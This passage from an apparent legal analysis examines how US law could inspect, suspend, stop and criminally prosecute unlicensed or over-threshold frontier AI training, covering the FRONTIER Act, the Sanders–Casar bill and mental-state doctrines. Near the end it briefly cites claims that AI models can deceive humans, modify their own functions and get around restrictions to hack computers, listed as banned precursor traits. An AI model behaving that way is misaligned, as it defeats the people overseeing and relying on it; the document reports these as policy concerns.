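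AI training probably isn't closely regulated in this sense. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court counted only four such industries in 45 years (liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards) and declined to add hotels. AI developers have almost no history of comparable regulation. The government's best reply is that hotels, as the Court noted, pose no clear and significant danger to the public, which is harder to say of frontier training. Congress could avoid much of the dispute by making consent to inspection a condition of the license, although a developer might still challenge a condition that went further than the regulation needed.

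The FRONTIER Act relies on private auditors and verifiers for this work. Developers must give them timely access to records, staff and systems, but can make auditors work on their premises and restrict copying and note-taking. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, the Sanders–Casar bill goes further by requiring AI labs to give the new department complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centers. Such broad access might be open to challenge under *Burger* unless regulations limited when inspectors could come and what they could examine.

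Inspectors at a known site can count chips, read meters, compare job logs with the developer's reports and rerun a test on a saved copy of the model. They can't tell by looking at a rack whether its chips are training a model or answering customers' questions, so they need the logs or some form of monitoring on the chips to find out.

### What police and grand juries can obtain

A criminal search requires probable cause, meaning a fair probability that evidence of a crime will be found in a particular place. The warrant must specify the place and what police may seize. In the hypothetical case, the data-center operator's report on day 40 might be enough, but a rumor that an illegal model was being trained somewhere would not. Police can seize the machines as evidence during the search, which a routine inspection usually doesn't allow.

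Prosecutors can demand documents without probable cause through a grand jury, the panel of citizens that decides whether to bring serious federal charges. Under *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991), a recipient who objects that the material is irrelevant must show there is no reasonable possibility that it will help the investigation. An agency with subpoena power has similar authority. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court compared agencies to grand juries and allowed them to investigate on suspicion alone, or just to make sure a company was obeying the law.

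The two methods therefore differ more in when they demand information than in how much they can demand. A licensing agency routinely receives reports from every license holder, while a grand jury usually starts work after someone has given prosecutors a reason to investigate. Agencies can also share information with prosecutors more easily than prosecutors can share it with agencies, because secrecy rules restrict who can see grand jury material. The FRONTIER Act gives its Under Secretary no general subpoena power, which is a serious gap if a developer's report is vague.

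#### Why a company cannot stay silent

The Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to give testimony that would incriminate them. Since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the Supreme Court has denied this right to corporations, partly because the state grants a corporation its powers and may ask how it has used them, and partly because much of the evidence of corporate crime is in the company's own files. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court required a company president to hand over corporate records even though they might incriminate him, but barred the government from telling the jury that he had produced them.

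An AI company would therefore have to produce its training logs, whether an agency or a grand jury asked for them. The engineer who launched the training run could still refuse to answer questions about it unless prosecutors granted immunity.

Reporting duties raise a related problem of self-incrimination when the activity to be reported is a crime. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that a gambler could refuse to register for a federal gambling tax because registering would have meant admitting offenses under other laws. An individual outsider might use the same defense for failing to report an illegal training run, but a company could not, and very few individuals could assemble a frontier cluster without a company.

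### Corrective orders, suspension and revocation

If an inspection finds a problem, the mildest response is a corrective order. The agency might require the developer to rerun a test, move the model weights to a more secure system, or pause until it has fixed a fault. The agency then has to inspect again, because it can't rely on the developer's word that the problem is fixed.

The agency suspends the license if the developer doesn't comply or if the problem is too dangerous to leave uncorrected. Federal law normally requires an agency to give a license holder written notice and a chance to comply before it starts proceedings to suspend or revoke the license. Exceptions apply to willful breaches and to cases where public health, interest or safety requires faster action. In version A of the invented case, where the licensed firm trained past its mandatory stop on day 60, the agency could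 probably use either exception.

The Constitution also allows some suspensions before a hearing. New York suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a hearing, but held that it owed him a prompt one afterward. An AI developer whose license was suspended this way could expect at least a prompt hearing too.

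Suspending a license makes further training unlawful but doesn't physically stop it, so a well-drafted license would also require the data-center operator to cut off computing power at the agency's request. Revoking the license ends the permission permanently but leaves the unfinished model in existence. If the agency suspended the license on day 70, the firm would already have a model trained with about 2.9×10^26 operations, nearly three times the legal threshold. The license should therefore specify whether the firm must delete the weights, seal them or hand them over.

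The FRONTIER Act is weak between the reporting stage and an emergency. If a verifier finds that a very large developer's safeguards are no longer adequate, it must file a supplemental report within seven days. The developer then has 21 days from receiving the report to send the Under Secretary its response and the verifier's opinion of that response. A developer training at the pace of the invented run could perform almost 9×10^25 more operations in those 21 days. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and strongly supports the bill, asked for more tools to make companies close known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

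### The FRONTIER Act's emergency stop order

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act allows the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model, but only if the Secretary finds an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar harm, which is much harder to establish than a breach of a license condition. In version A, the missing test results would not by themselves justify an emergency order.

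The Secretary can issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, before making a full written finding. The developer must first get notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. If the danger is too close for that, the Secretary can skip these steps but must explain why in writing and promptly give the developer a chance to fix the problem afterward. The order takes effect when the developer receives it, and the deadlines then run as follows.

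| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Developer applies for an expedited hearing | 10 days after service of the order |
| Secretary holds the hearing and decides | 30 days after receiving the application |
| Provisional order lapses | 45 days after service, or 7 days after the hearing decision if that is sooner |
| Final order lapses | 90 days after issue, unless renewed |
| Secretary answers a request to lift an order | 14 days after receiving it |

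The Secretary can make a provisional order final only while it is in force, and only with a full written finding. A developer that waits until day 10 to ask for a hearing may not get a decision until day 40, which leaves the Secretary five days to issue a final order. The Secretary can renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time, but cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts. A provisional and a final order together can last 135 days, longer than the 120-day run.

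At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define the phrase, but in federal contracting rules it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a lower standard than "more likely than not." A low standard makes sense for a short emergency stop, but it is harder to justify as 90-day renewals add up.

#### What the order covers

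An order automatically covers modified versions of the model, including those made by fine-tuning it, compressing it or merging it with another model. It also covers any model developed after the order was served and trained in substantial part on the original's outputs, weights or internal representations. Without that rule, a developer could use the suspended model to train a new one and continue under a different name. The Secretary can write a narrower order, such as one that allows use only with certain safeguards.

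The order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts together with them. A cloud provider that knowingly kept the run going could therefore be liable. The order would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights and worked alone.

The bill leaves some doubt about how early the Secretary could act. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer might argue that no such model exists until the run passes that threshold, on day 24 in the invented case. The government could reply that the bill's definition of a frontier developer includes a firm that has only started training. Congress should clarify this in the bill, because a stop order is most useful early in a run.

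#### Court review and penalties

Except on constitutional claims, courts cannot review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. If the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse after 45 days, a developer may never get an ordinary court ruling on whether the order was lawful. Developers have good reason to object, since 45 idle days would cost the invented firm about $260 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour.

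The federal district court in Washington, D.C., hears challenges to final orders. It must set a schedule within 10 days, and the order stays in force meanwhile unless the judge suspends it. The court can overturn the order if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Under that standard, courts usually defer considerably to the agency's technical judgments.

Anyone bound by an order who violates it faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. The Attorney General can also ask the court for an injunction without showing irreparable harm, which is usually required. A person who willfully violates an order, or willfully directs someone else to, faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Defendants in these enforcement cases, even criminal ones, cannot contest the validity of the final order.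 The Supreme Court accepted a similar restriction for wartime price controls in *Yakus v. United States* (1944), but a defendant facing prison would very likely challenge this restriction.

#### Who should be able to stop a model?

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The government has already used export controls to stop models. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic halted access to two models on June 12, 2026, because of US export controls, and restored it on July 1 after the government lifted the restrictions. The Act would prohibit officials from using export controls this way if they were acting substantially because of imminent catastrophic risk.

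Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, under which the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Asking a judge first protects developers against a Secretary who acts for political reasons. But it also delays the suspension, possibly by a few hours if the judge treats the request as an emergency, or by weeks if the judge wants to hear technical experts.

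The text of section 8 may still change. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September, Representative Obernolte hoped the House Energy and Commerce Committee would hold a hearing on the bill in November. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was reworking the bill and might advance it without him. Her version would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build new models. A second bipartisan proposal, the SAFE AI Act, also includes emergency authority to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

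### Agency proof and the right to a jury

The lower standard of proof in agency cases usually applies even to accusations of serious wrongdoing. In *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), the Securities and Exchange Commission had permanently barred a mutual fund manager from the investment advisory business for fraud. He argued that such a severe sanction required clear and convincing evidence, but the Supreme Court held that allegations in formal hearings under the federal Administrative Procedure Act need only be more likely true than not. An AI agency could revoke a license on the same standard unless Congress chose another one.

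Fines are more complicated because the defendant may have a right to a jury. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court treated the remedy as the most important factor in deciding whether that right applied. Civil penalties punish people, and historically courts with juries heard such cases, while courts of equity issued injunctions without juries. A suspension or stop order looks more like an injunction than a fine, so *Jarkesy* probably doesn't require a jury for one, although the Court has not decided the point. Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling could put more than 200 penalty statutes in doubt.

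The Supreme Court's later ruling on communications fines removed some of that doubt. As the Congressional Research Service recounts, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ordered four mobile carriers in 2024 to pay a total of about $196 million over their handling of customers' location data. The carriers paid and appealed, arguing that they had been denied a jury. The Court ruled against them 8 to 1 because a carrier could refuse to pay and get a jury trial if the Justice Department sued within its five-year limit.

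Other features of the FCC's system supported this result. The FCC charges no interest on unpaid penalties, and it cannot use an unpaid order against a company in other proceedings unless a court has ordered payment. The second restriction would constrain a licensing agency more. If Congress copied the FCC's system, the agency could not refuse a developer's next training license because the developer had ignored a fine. It could still rely on the underlying breach, but would have to prove it in the licensing case.

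The Congressional Research Service suggests that more companies may now refuse to pay and wait for a trial. Agencies would then depend more on the Justice Department, which has its own priorities and may decline to sue. Congress could reduce this dependence by letting an agency bring its own cases. The FRONTIER Act avoids the *Jarkesy* problem by requiring the Attorney General or a state attorney general to sue for its penalties from the start, but this means the Commerce Department cannot collect a fine by itself.

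### Dependence on the industry

An agency that regulates a complex industry often relies on the industry's help to understand it. That reliance can lead to regulatory capture, in which the agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to oversee. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. A training license could have that effect, since established developers can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than a new firm can.

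Anthropic's draft bill shows that a company can influence its own regulation before a law passes. The bill proposes the threshold for stopping the company's models, which official could ask for a stop, and how evaluators would be paid. CNA reports that the draft would let labs pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. This doesn't make the proposals wrong, and Anthropic probably knows more about testing frontier models than most congressional offices do. But Congress needs its own experts to tell which provisions are technically necessary and which are merely convenient for the company.

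What an agency can find out also depends on its funding. An earlier draft of the House package would have authorized $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, authorizes no money, and the fees it charges developers cover only the cost of registration. Under the bill's definition, a very large developer has spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, an average of more than 30 times the center's proposed budget each year. The agency would struggle to match the salaries at such a company, and staff who hoped to work there later might hesitate to antagonize it.

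Companies can also pressure an agency over a particular case. Lau and colleagues recount a New York Times report about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-center company and major Nvidia customer that the Commerce Department suspected of smuggling chips. Commerce agents investigated it for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Nvidia may not have influenced the decision, but the case is relevant because under section 8 the head of the Commerce Department would decide whether to stop a frontier model.

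The FRONTIER Act partly protects against capture by having the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, report every year on whether verifiers are still independent of the AI industry. The officials who license the verifiers face no similar annual check. Prosecutors are less exposed to capture because they deal with many industries and have no continuing relationship with one developer, but they would still need some of the same scarce specialists to explain a training run to a jury.

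## What must a prosecutor prove to convict someone of unlawful training?

A prosecutor must prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *In re Winship* (1970). For the outsider in version B of the invented case, the physical elements are that someone trained a model, the run passed 10^26 operations, the firm had no license, and the accused took part. Logs, invoices and the licensing office's files can prove most of this. What the accused knew is usually harder to prove, and how much it matters depends on the mental state the legislature required for conviction.

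### The ladder of mental states

Many American criminal codes take their definitions of mental states from the Model Penal Code, a template published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Federal regulatory crimes often use an additional term, willfulness, and a few require no mental state at all. The table runs from the least to the most demanding standard and assumes that police searched the firm on day 40, when the training run had used about 1.7×10^26 operations.

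| Mental state | What the prosecutor must show | Evidence that would show it in version B | Defense that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The act alone | Chip logs above 10^26 operations and no license on file | The run was smaller, or someone else ran it |
| Negligence | A reasonable person would have noticed the risk | Nobody at the firm counted operations, although the limit was well known in the industry | A careful developer could have made the same mistake |
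| Recklessness | The accused noticed a substantial and unjustifiable risk and went ahead | An engineer's warning on day 5 that the run might pass the limit, and a manager's reply to carry on | The manager did not take in the warning, or had reason to think the risk was small |
| Knowledge | The accused knew the facts that made the run illegal | A plan for 5×10^26 operations with the accused's signature | A genuine mistake about the size of the run, even a foolish one |
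| Willfulness | The accused knew that the conduct was unlawful | False names on the chip rental, or a lawyer's memo advising that the firm needed a license | An honest belief that the law did not cover the run |

Negligence and recklessness differ in whether the accused noticed the risk. A manager who never opened an engineer's warning may be negligent, while one who read it and went ahead anyway is reckless. Criminal negligence also normally requires a gross departure from reasonable care, beyond the ordinary carelessness that supports a civil claim.

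Acting knowingly usually requires awareness of the facts, while acting willfully also requires some awareness of the law. A manager who signed the training plan without ever having heard of the licensing statute acted knowingly but not willfully.

A prosecutor can meet a knowledge requirement by proving willful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court applied this criminal-law doctrine to a patent case, requiring that the defendant believed there was a high probability that a fact existed and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A chief executive who told staff to stop reporting the operation count would probably meet that test.

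Few outsiders could plausibly claim not to know how big their training run was. A firm that rents 120,000 chips will have a plan, and the plan will contain either the number of operations or the figures needed to calculate it. Prosecutors should therefore be able to prove that whoever approved the plan knew the facts. Willfulness is harder to prove, because the firm can say that it read the law differently.

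### What courts do when a statute is silent or unclear

Legislatures often define crimes without specifying a mental state. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a scrap dealer had collected spent bomb casings from an Air Force range in Michigan and sold them for an $84 profit. He said he thought the Air Force had abandoned them, but the trial judge told the jury that this was no defense. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction, holding that Congress had not abolished the traditional requirement of a guilty mind for theft just by not mentioning it. The Court accepted that "public welfare" offenses, such as selling impure food, could be punished without proof of a guilty mind, partly because their penalties were usually small.

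If unlawful training carried a prison term of ten or twenty years, prosecutors would probably have to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the training unlawful. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), police found a rifle that had been modified to fire automatically, and prosecutors charged its owner with possessing an unregistered machine gun. He said it had never fired automatically while he had it. The statute didn't mention knowledge, but the Court required proof that he knew of the features that made the rifle a machine gun, partly because the crime carried up to ten years in prison and because millions of people own guns lawfully.

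Prosecutors would rely on *United States v. Freed* (1971), in which the Supreme Court did not require proof that the defendants knew their hand grenades were unregistered, because anyone who has a grenade should expect the law to regulate it. A grenade is an imperfect analogy for a cluster of 120,000 chips, which looks like any other large data center, and most of those are legal. But the people who plan a frontier run are specialists who would be expected to know that the government regulates it. A court would probably follow *Staples* in requiring proof that the accused knew the scale of the run, but might follow *Freed* in not requiring proof that they knew about the licensing rule.

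If a statute does not specify a mental state, proving negligence is unlikely to be enough for a conviction. In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), a jury convicted a man for posting violent messages about his estranged wife on Facebook, based on how a reasonable person would understand them. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the jury had not considered his own state of mind. Congress can still choose negligence or strict liability for a training offense, but it should do so explicitly.

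#### Willful violations of a licensing rule

*Bryan v. United States* (1998) is the closest precedent for a firm that trains without a license. Sillasse Bryan used other people to buy pistols in Ohio and resold them on Brooklyn street corners without a federal dealer's license. The statute punished willful violations, and he argued that prosecutors had to prove he knew about the licensing requirement. The Court held that they had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew which law he was breaking. They could prove he knew it was unlawful from his promise to file off the serial numbers.

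An outsider that hid its cluster behind a shell company would be in much the same position as Bryan, because hiding the cluster suggests that it knew the training was illegal. A firm that advertised its run on its website would be harder to convict, because openness suggests that it thought the run was legal. Congress can also set a stricter standard. For some tax crimes, the Court has required proof that the defendant knew of the specific legal duty, because tax law is complicated. Export controls also punish willful violations, and their enforcement shows how the standard works in practice.

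#### Knowing that the act was unauthorized

*Ruan v. United States* (2022) concerned two doctors whose registration with the Drug Enforcement Administration allowed them to prescribe controlled drugs, but only for a legitimate medical purpose and in the usual course of professional practice. Juries convicted Xiulu Ruan and Shakeel Kahn of prescribing outside those limits, and judges sentenced each of them to more than 20 years in prison. The statute makes it a crime, "except as authorized", to distribute drugs "knowingly or intentionally". The Supreme Court had to decide whether "knowingly" applied only to distributing the drugs or also to the lack of authorization.

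The Supreme Court held that the requirement of knowledge or intent applied both to prescribing the drug and to doing so without authorization. Once a doctor produces some evidence of authorization, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the doctor knew the prescription was unauthorized, or intended it to be. The government had proposed a weaker test, under which a doctor would be guilty for failing to make an objectively reasonable effort to comply. The Court rejected this because guilt would depend on what a hypothetical reasonable doctor would have believed, rather than on what the defendant believed. Prosecutors can still use circumstantial evidence, and the more unreasonable the claimed belief, the less likely a jury is to accept it. Justice Alito, who agreed that the lower courts had erred, would have required the doctor to prove authorization as a defense.

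If Congress copied this wording for AI, *Ruan* would help the license holder in version A far more than the outsider. A licensed firm that trained past its compulsory stop on day 60 could say it thought the condition only required it to submit the test results eventually. The prosecutor would then have to prove that the firm didn't believe this. The outsider never applied for a license, so it would have no evidence of authorization. But one of the outsider's engineers could defend herself under *Ruan* if her chief executive had shown her a forged license, and so could a data-center operator that had received the same document.

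*Ruan* interprets one statute, so Congress could avoid its result by drafting differently, for example by requiring only recklessness about whether a license covers the run. Clear license conditions would also help prosecutors. The Court described the prescribing rule as ambiguous and open to different interpretations, but an instruction to stop at 2.5×10^26 operations is much clearer.

### The 2025 order on overcriminalization

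President Trump's Executive Order 14294, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations* (May 2025), discourages criminal enforcement of agency rules. Under the order, prosecution is most appropriate for people who know or can be presumed to know what a rule requires and willingly choose not to comply, causing or risking substantial public harm. For strict liability offenses, agencies should consider civil enforcement first.

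The order also requires each agency to list the regulatory crimes it enforces, with the penalty and mental state for each. When an agency issues a new rule with criminal penalties, the text should specify the required mental state. An AI agency that maintained the computation threshold by regulation would therefore have to say whether a developer that crossed it by mistake had committed a crime. When deciding whether to refer a case to prosecutors, agencies are to consider, among other things, whether the person had specialized knowledge or a license in the industry. Nearly everyone capable of a frontier run has that knowledge, so this factor would favor referral.

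The order might have little effect on AI. It exempts enforcement of national security laws, and the government would very likely treat a ban on unauthorized frontier training as one of those laws. An executive order also cannot change a mental state requirement that Congress has written into a statute, and a later president could revoke the order.

### Convicting an executive who did not run the training

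Under the responsible-officer doctrine, prosecutors can convict a manager of an offense that the manager neither committed nor knew about. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a Buffalo drug company that had shipped mislabeled and adulterated drugs, although the jury could not agree on whether the company itself was guilty. The Court required only that he had a responsible share in the business process that led to the shipment.

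*United States v. Park* (1975) applied this to a much larger firm. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, when federal inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. He was convicted and fined $250. Park said he had delegated the problem to people he trusted, but the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had not done so. A manager in that position can argue that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

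If a training ban adopted this doctrine, the chief executive of the invented firm could be guilty without having read any messages about the run. Courts would probably resist that result. Dotterweich and Park were convicted of misdemeanors under the food and drug laws, which carry at most a year in prison for a first offense. The longest modern sentences under the doctrine have been far shorter than those proposed for AI. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), a federal appeals court upheld three months in prison for each of two egg-company executives after a salmonella outbreak. If a conviction could bring 20 years in prison, judges would have the same reason as in *Staples* to require proof of a guilty mind.

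Under the Sanders–Casar bill, company decision-makers can be imprisoned only if they were reckless, so holding the position is not enough. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would need evidence that the decision-maker had been warned of the danger, or was at least aware of it.

#### The company and its scattered knowledge

The company is easier to convict. Since *New York Central Railroad v. United States* (1909), federal courts have held companies criminally liable for what employees do within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for the company's benefit. If an engineer secretly extended a training run to please his managers, the firm could be guilty even if company policy forbade it. Prosecutors may consider a good compliance program when deciding whether to charge, but it is not a defense in itself.

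Large projects make it difficult to prove what any one person knew. In the invented firm, the cluster manager might know only how many chips were running, the research lead only the size of the model, and the lawyer only that nobody had applied for a license. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add up what different employees knew, after the bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. Other courts are more skeptical. In a 2010 civil fraud case, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., doubted that different employees' innocent knowledge could be combined to show a guilty mind.

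This method can convict only the company. To convict an individual, prosecutors usually need documents and cooperating witnesses, often junior staff who testify in return for leniency. Congress could make this easier by requiring a named officer to certify the operation count before and after every run. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act has a similar requirement for company accounts. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the false certification is willful. Certification would work well for licensed developers, but not for those operating outside the licensing system, because they wouldn't file anything.

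### An offense defined by computation

Developers can check whether a training run would exceed a computation limit before they start. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word) of training data, so a model with 2 trillion parameters trained on 42 trillion tokens needs about 5×10^26 operations. The developer chooses both figures, so it has fair notice, and a prosecutor may need only a planning document to prove what it knew.

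The formula can undercount the operations that the chips perform. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later, which can raise the number of operations by about a third. A run that uses 8×10^25 operations by the formula would then use nearly 1.1×10^26 on the chips, and only the second count would make it criminal. A statute also needs to specify whether to count failed runs, experiments, and the computation that another model used to write the training data. A developer who honestly used the lower figure would have a complete defense under a knowledge standard but none under strict liability.

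Adding a cost limit does not solve the problem. SB 3444, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the hypothetical run would pass the cost limit on day 18, almost a week before it passed the operations limit. But a firm that owned its chips could dispute that price.

#### Splitting a run

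A developer could also split the training into smaller runs. Six consecutive runs of 8.3×10^25 operations, each starting from the model the last one produced, would add up to about the hypothetical 5×10^26. California's SB 53 addresses the simplest case, in which one developer does all the runs, by counting later fine-tuning. Prosecution is harder if several companies pass the model between them, because each can say it did not know what the others had done. Prosecutors would then need messages showing a common plan, which they could charge as a conspiracy.

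Banking law has dealt with a similar trick. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so Congress made it a crime to split a transaction to avoid the report. Waldemar Ratzlaf, who owed a Nevada casino $160,000, went from bank to bank buying cashier's checks for just under $10,000 each. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the statute punished only willful violations and prosecutors had not proved that he knew splitting was illegal. Congress removed the willfulness requirement for this offense the same year. A training law could make it a separate offense to split a run to evade the limit. Prosecutors could then prove the offense by showing the purpose of the split, without proving that the accused knew it was illegal.

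#### Stopping a run below the limit

If police arrive on day 20, the hypothetical run has used only about 8.3×10^25 operations and the offense is incomplete. Federal law has no general crime of attempt, so Congress would have to criminalize attempts in the statute itself, as the Sanders–Casar bill's sponsors say their bill does. Attempt normally requires proof that the accused intended to complete the crime and took a substantial step toward it. The signed plan and the running cluster would be strong evidence of both. Prosecutors would therefore have to prove intent for an unfinished run, even if recklessness were enough to convict for a finished one.

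### An offense defined by capability

Banning a capability targets the danger more directly. The ban would cover a dangerous model trained with little computation but not a huge weather-forecasting model. But developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training. They can forecast some overall measures of performance fairly well from the amount of computation, but are much worse at predicting when a particular skill will appear.

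A guilty mind must normally exist at the time of the guilty act, so someone who discovers a forbidden capability only after training did not knowingly train a model that had it. If the law required knowledge, prosecutors could convict only people who set out to build the capability, or who kept or used the model after the tests. Representative Ro Khanna's planned bill focuses on later acts. According to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*, it would impose criminal penalties on developers who "knowingly deploy an unauthorized system" or who disable safeguards, logging or kill switches. A developer should know by the time of deployment whether the system is authorized.

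A finished model's capabilities can also change without further training. Users may find a better way to prompt it or connect it to new software tools, and it may then complete tasks it had failed before. A developer could therefore obey the law at first and later possess a prohibited system without having changed it.

The definition of superintelligence affects how easy the offense is to prove. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) defines it as AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, so a defendant could rebut the charge by finding one task at which people still did better. The Sanders–Casar bill requires superiority across most domains, which is easier to prove but leaves the parties to argue about what counts as a domain and how many there are.

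The word "knowingly" does little to narrow an offense if nearly every model has the forbidden trait. The Tennessee bill has this weakness because developers cannot train a model to converse while excluding companionship and advice, according to National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026).

#### Fair notice and vagueness

The Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a criminal law to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids and to set standards that prevent arbitrary enforcement. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes presenting "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to apply that phrase to an imagined typical version of the crime rather than to what the defendant had done, and they could not agree on the results. The Court said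 it did not doubt that laws applying a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct are constitutional.

Judging an existing model by a published test would resemble the second kind of law, but asking whether one of its traits might someday help produce a much more powerful system is closer to what the Court struck down.

### The dispute over "precursor characteristics"

The Sanders–Casar bill bans both superintelligence and systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Del Schlangen reports in the libertarian magazine Reason that the bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any of them, and the ban covers internal use. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’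 ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. The *UK ASI Draft Bill* from ControlAI, a group campaigning against superintelligence, also restricts precursors.

Schlangen objects that the bill would outlaw systems that frontier developers already have. His best evidence is the sponsors' own press release, which said that current models can "automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, another trait the bill lists. He also cites a November 2026 estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. He notes that people could argue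 about whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but that the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

Schlangen seems right about the wording. The deception trait may be even broader, because almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie when asked. A prosecutor would probably have to prove more than that ability, but the sponsors' descriptions don't make clear how much more. Tom's Guide says the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, which leaves open whether it would prohibit the most advanced ones.

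The sponsors might accept much of this. In the release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted, Casar says the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including AI's ability to develop new AI in place of humans. He and Sanders describe companies as racing ahead with a technology that nobody can fully predict or control. If they are right, a law that applied only once superintelligence existed would come too late, and developers might build around a narrow list. In a radio interview that WYSO carried, Casar compared superintelligence to a superweapon and said no company should be able to build AI that humans could not control. Some people in the industry agree. "We shouldn't be playing such games," a researcher on OpenAI's safety team told the Associated Press, in a report that appeared in the Los Angeles Times.

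This is a strong argument for stopping such systems early, but a weaker one for imprisoning people under wording that might cover systems already in use. Congress cannot punish a developer for training a model before the law took effect, but it can punish continued possession afterward. A company that held a model with a listed trait when the law took effect could be committing a crime by leaving it on a server. The sponsors also want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that they expect companies to report such models. Companies would be more willing to report them if the law clearly protected those that did so promptly.

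Reason reports that in November Casar suggested a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which might attract Republican votes. Such a bill would have to define the term, because the September text mentions it once without defining it.

#### Applying the recklessness standard

Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. But covering recklessness solves the timing problem, because a prosecutor can convict a developer who saw a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the model would be able to automate AI research and trained it anyway, even if the developer didn't know this for certain when training began.

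Frontier companies would find it hard to claim they had not noticed the risk. A prosecutor could show a jury their safety frameworks, which describe the capabilities they are watching for, and their executives' public statements about the dangers. But general warnings about AI are poor evidence that a particular manager expected a particular model to have a listed trait. An internal forecast that the model would have that trait would be much stronger evidence.

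The defense's best argument is that the risk was not "unjustifiable." Developers could say that the expected medical or scientific benefits justified a modest risk, and that they had tested the model at every stage. Jurors might reasonably disagree, so similar companies could get different verdicts. Careful developers could also be easier to convict, because their tests and warnings create a record of what they knew. A company that ran no tests would leave less evidence, although a jury could find it reckless to train without tests despite a known risk.

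Illinois's SB 3444 applies the same mental state to harm that has already happened. It would protect developers that publish safety protocols from liability for critical harms unless they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A jury could consider whether the developer had ignored the danger before an actual disaster, whereas under the Sanders–Casar bill it would have to judge the risk when no disaster had occurred. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants Congress to confront the danger, told Roll Call that a more measured approach was necessary.

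### Reasonable doubt and disputed technical evidence

The prosecutor must prove each element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt, so a jury can convict without knowing the exact size of a training run if it is sure that the run passed the limit.

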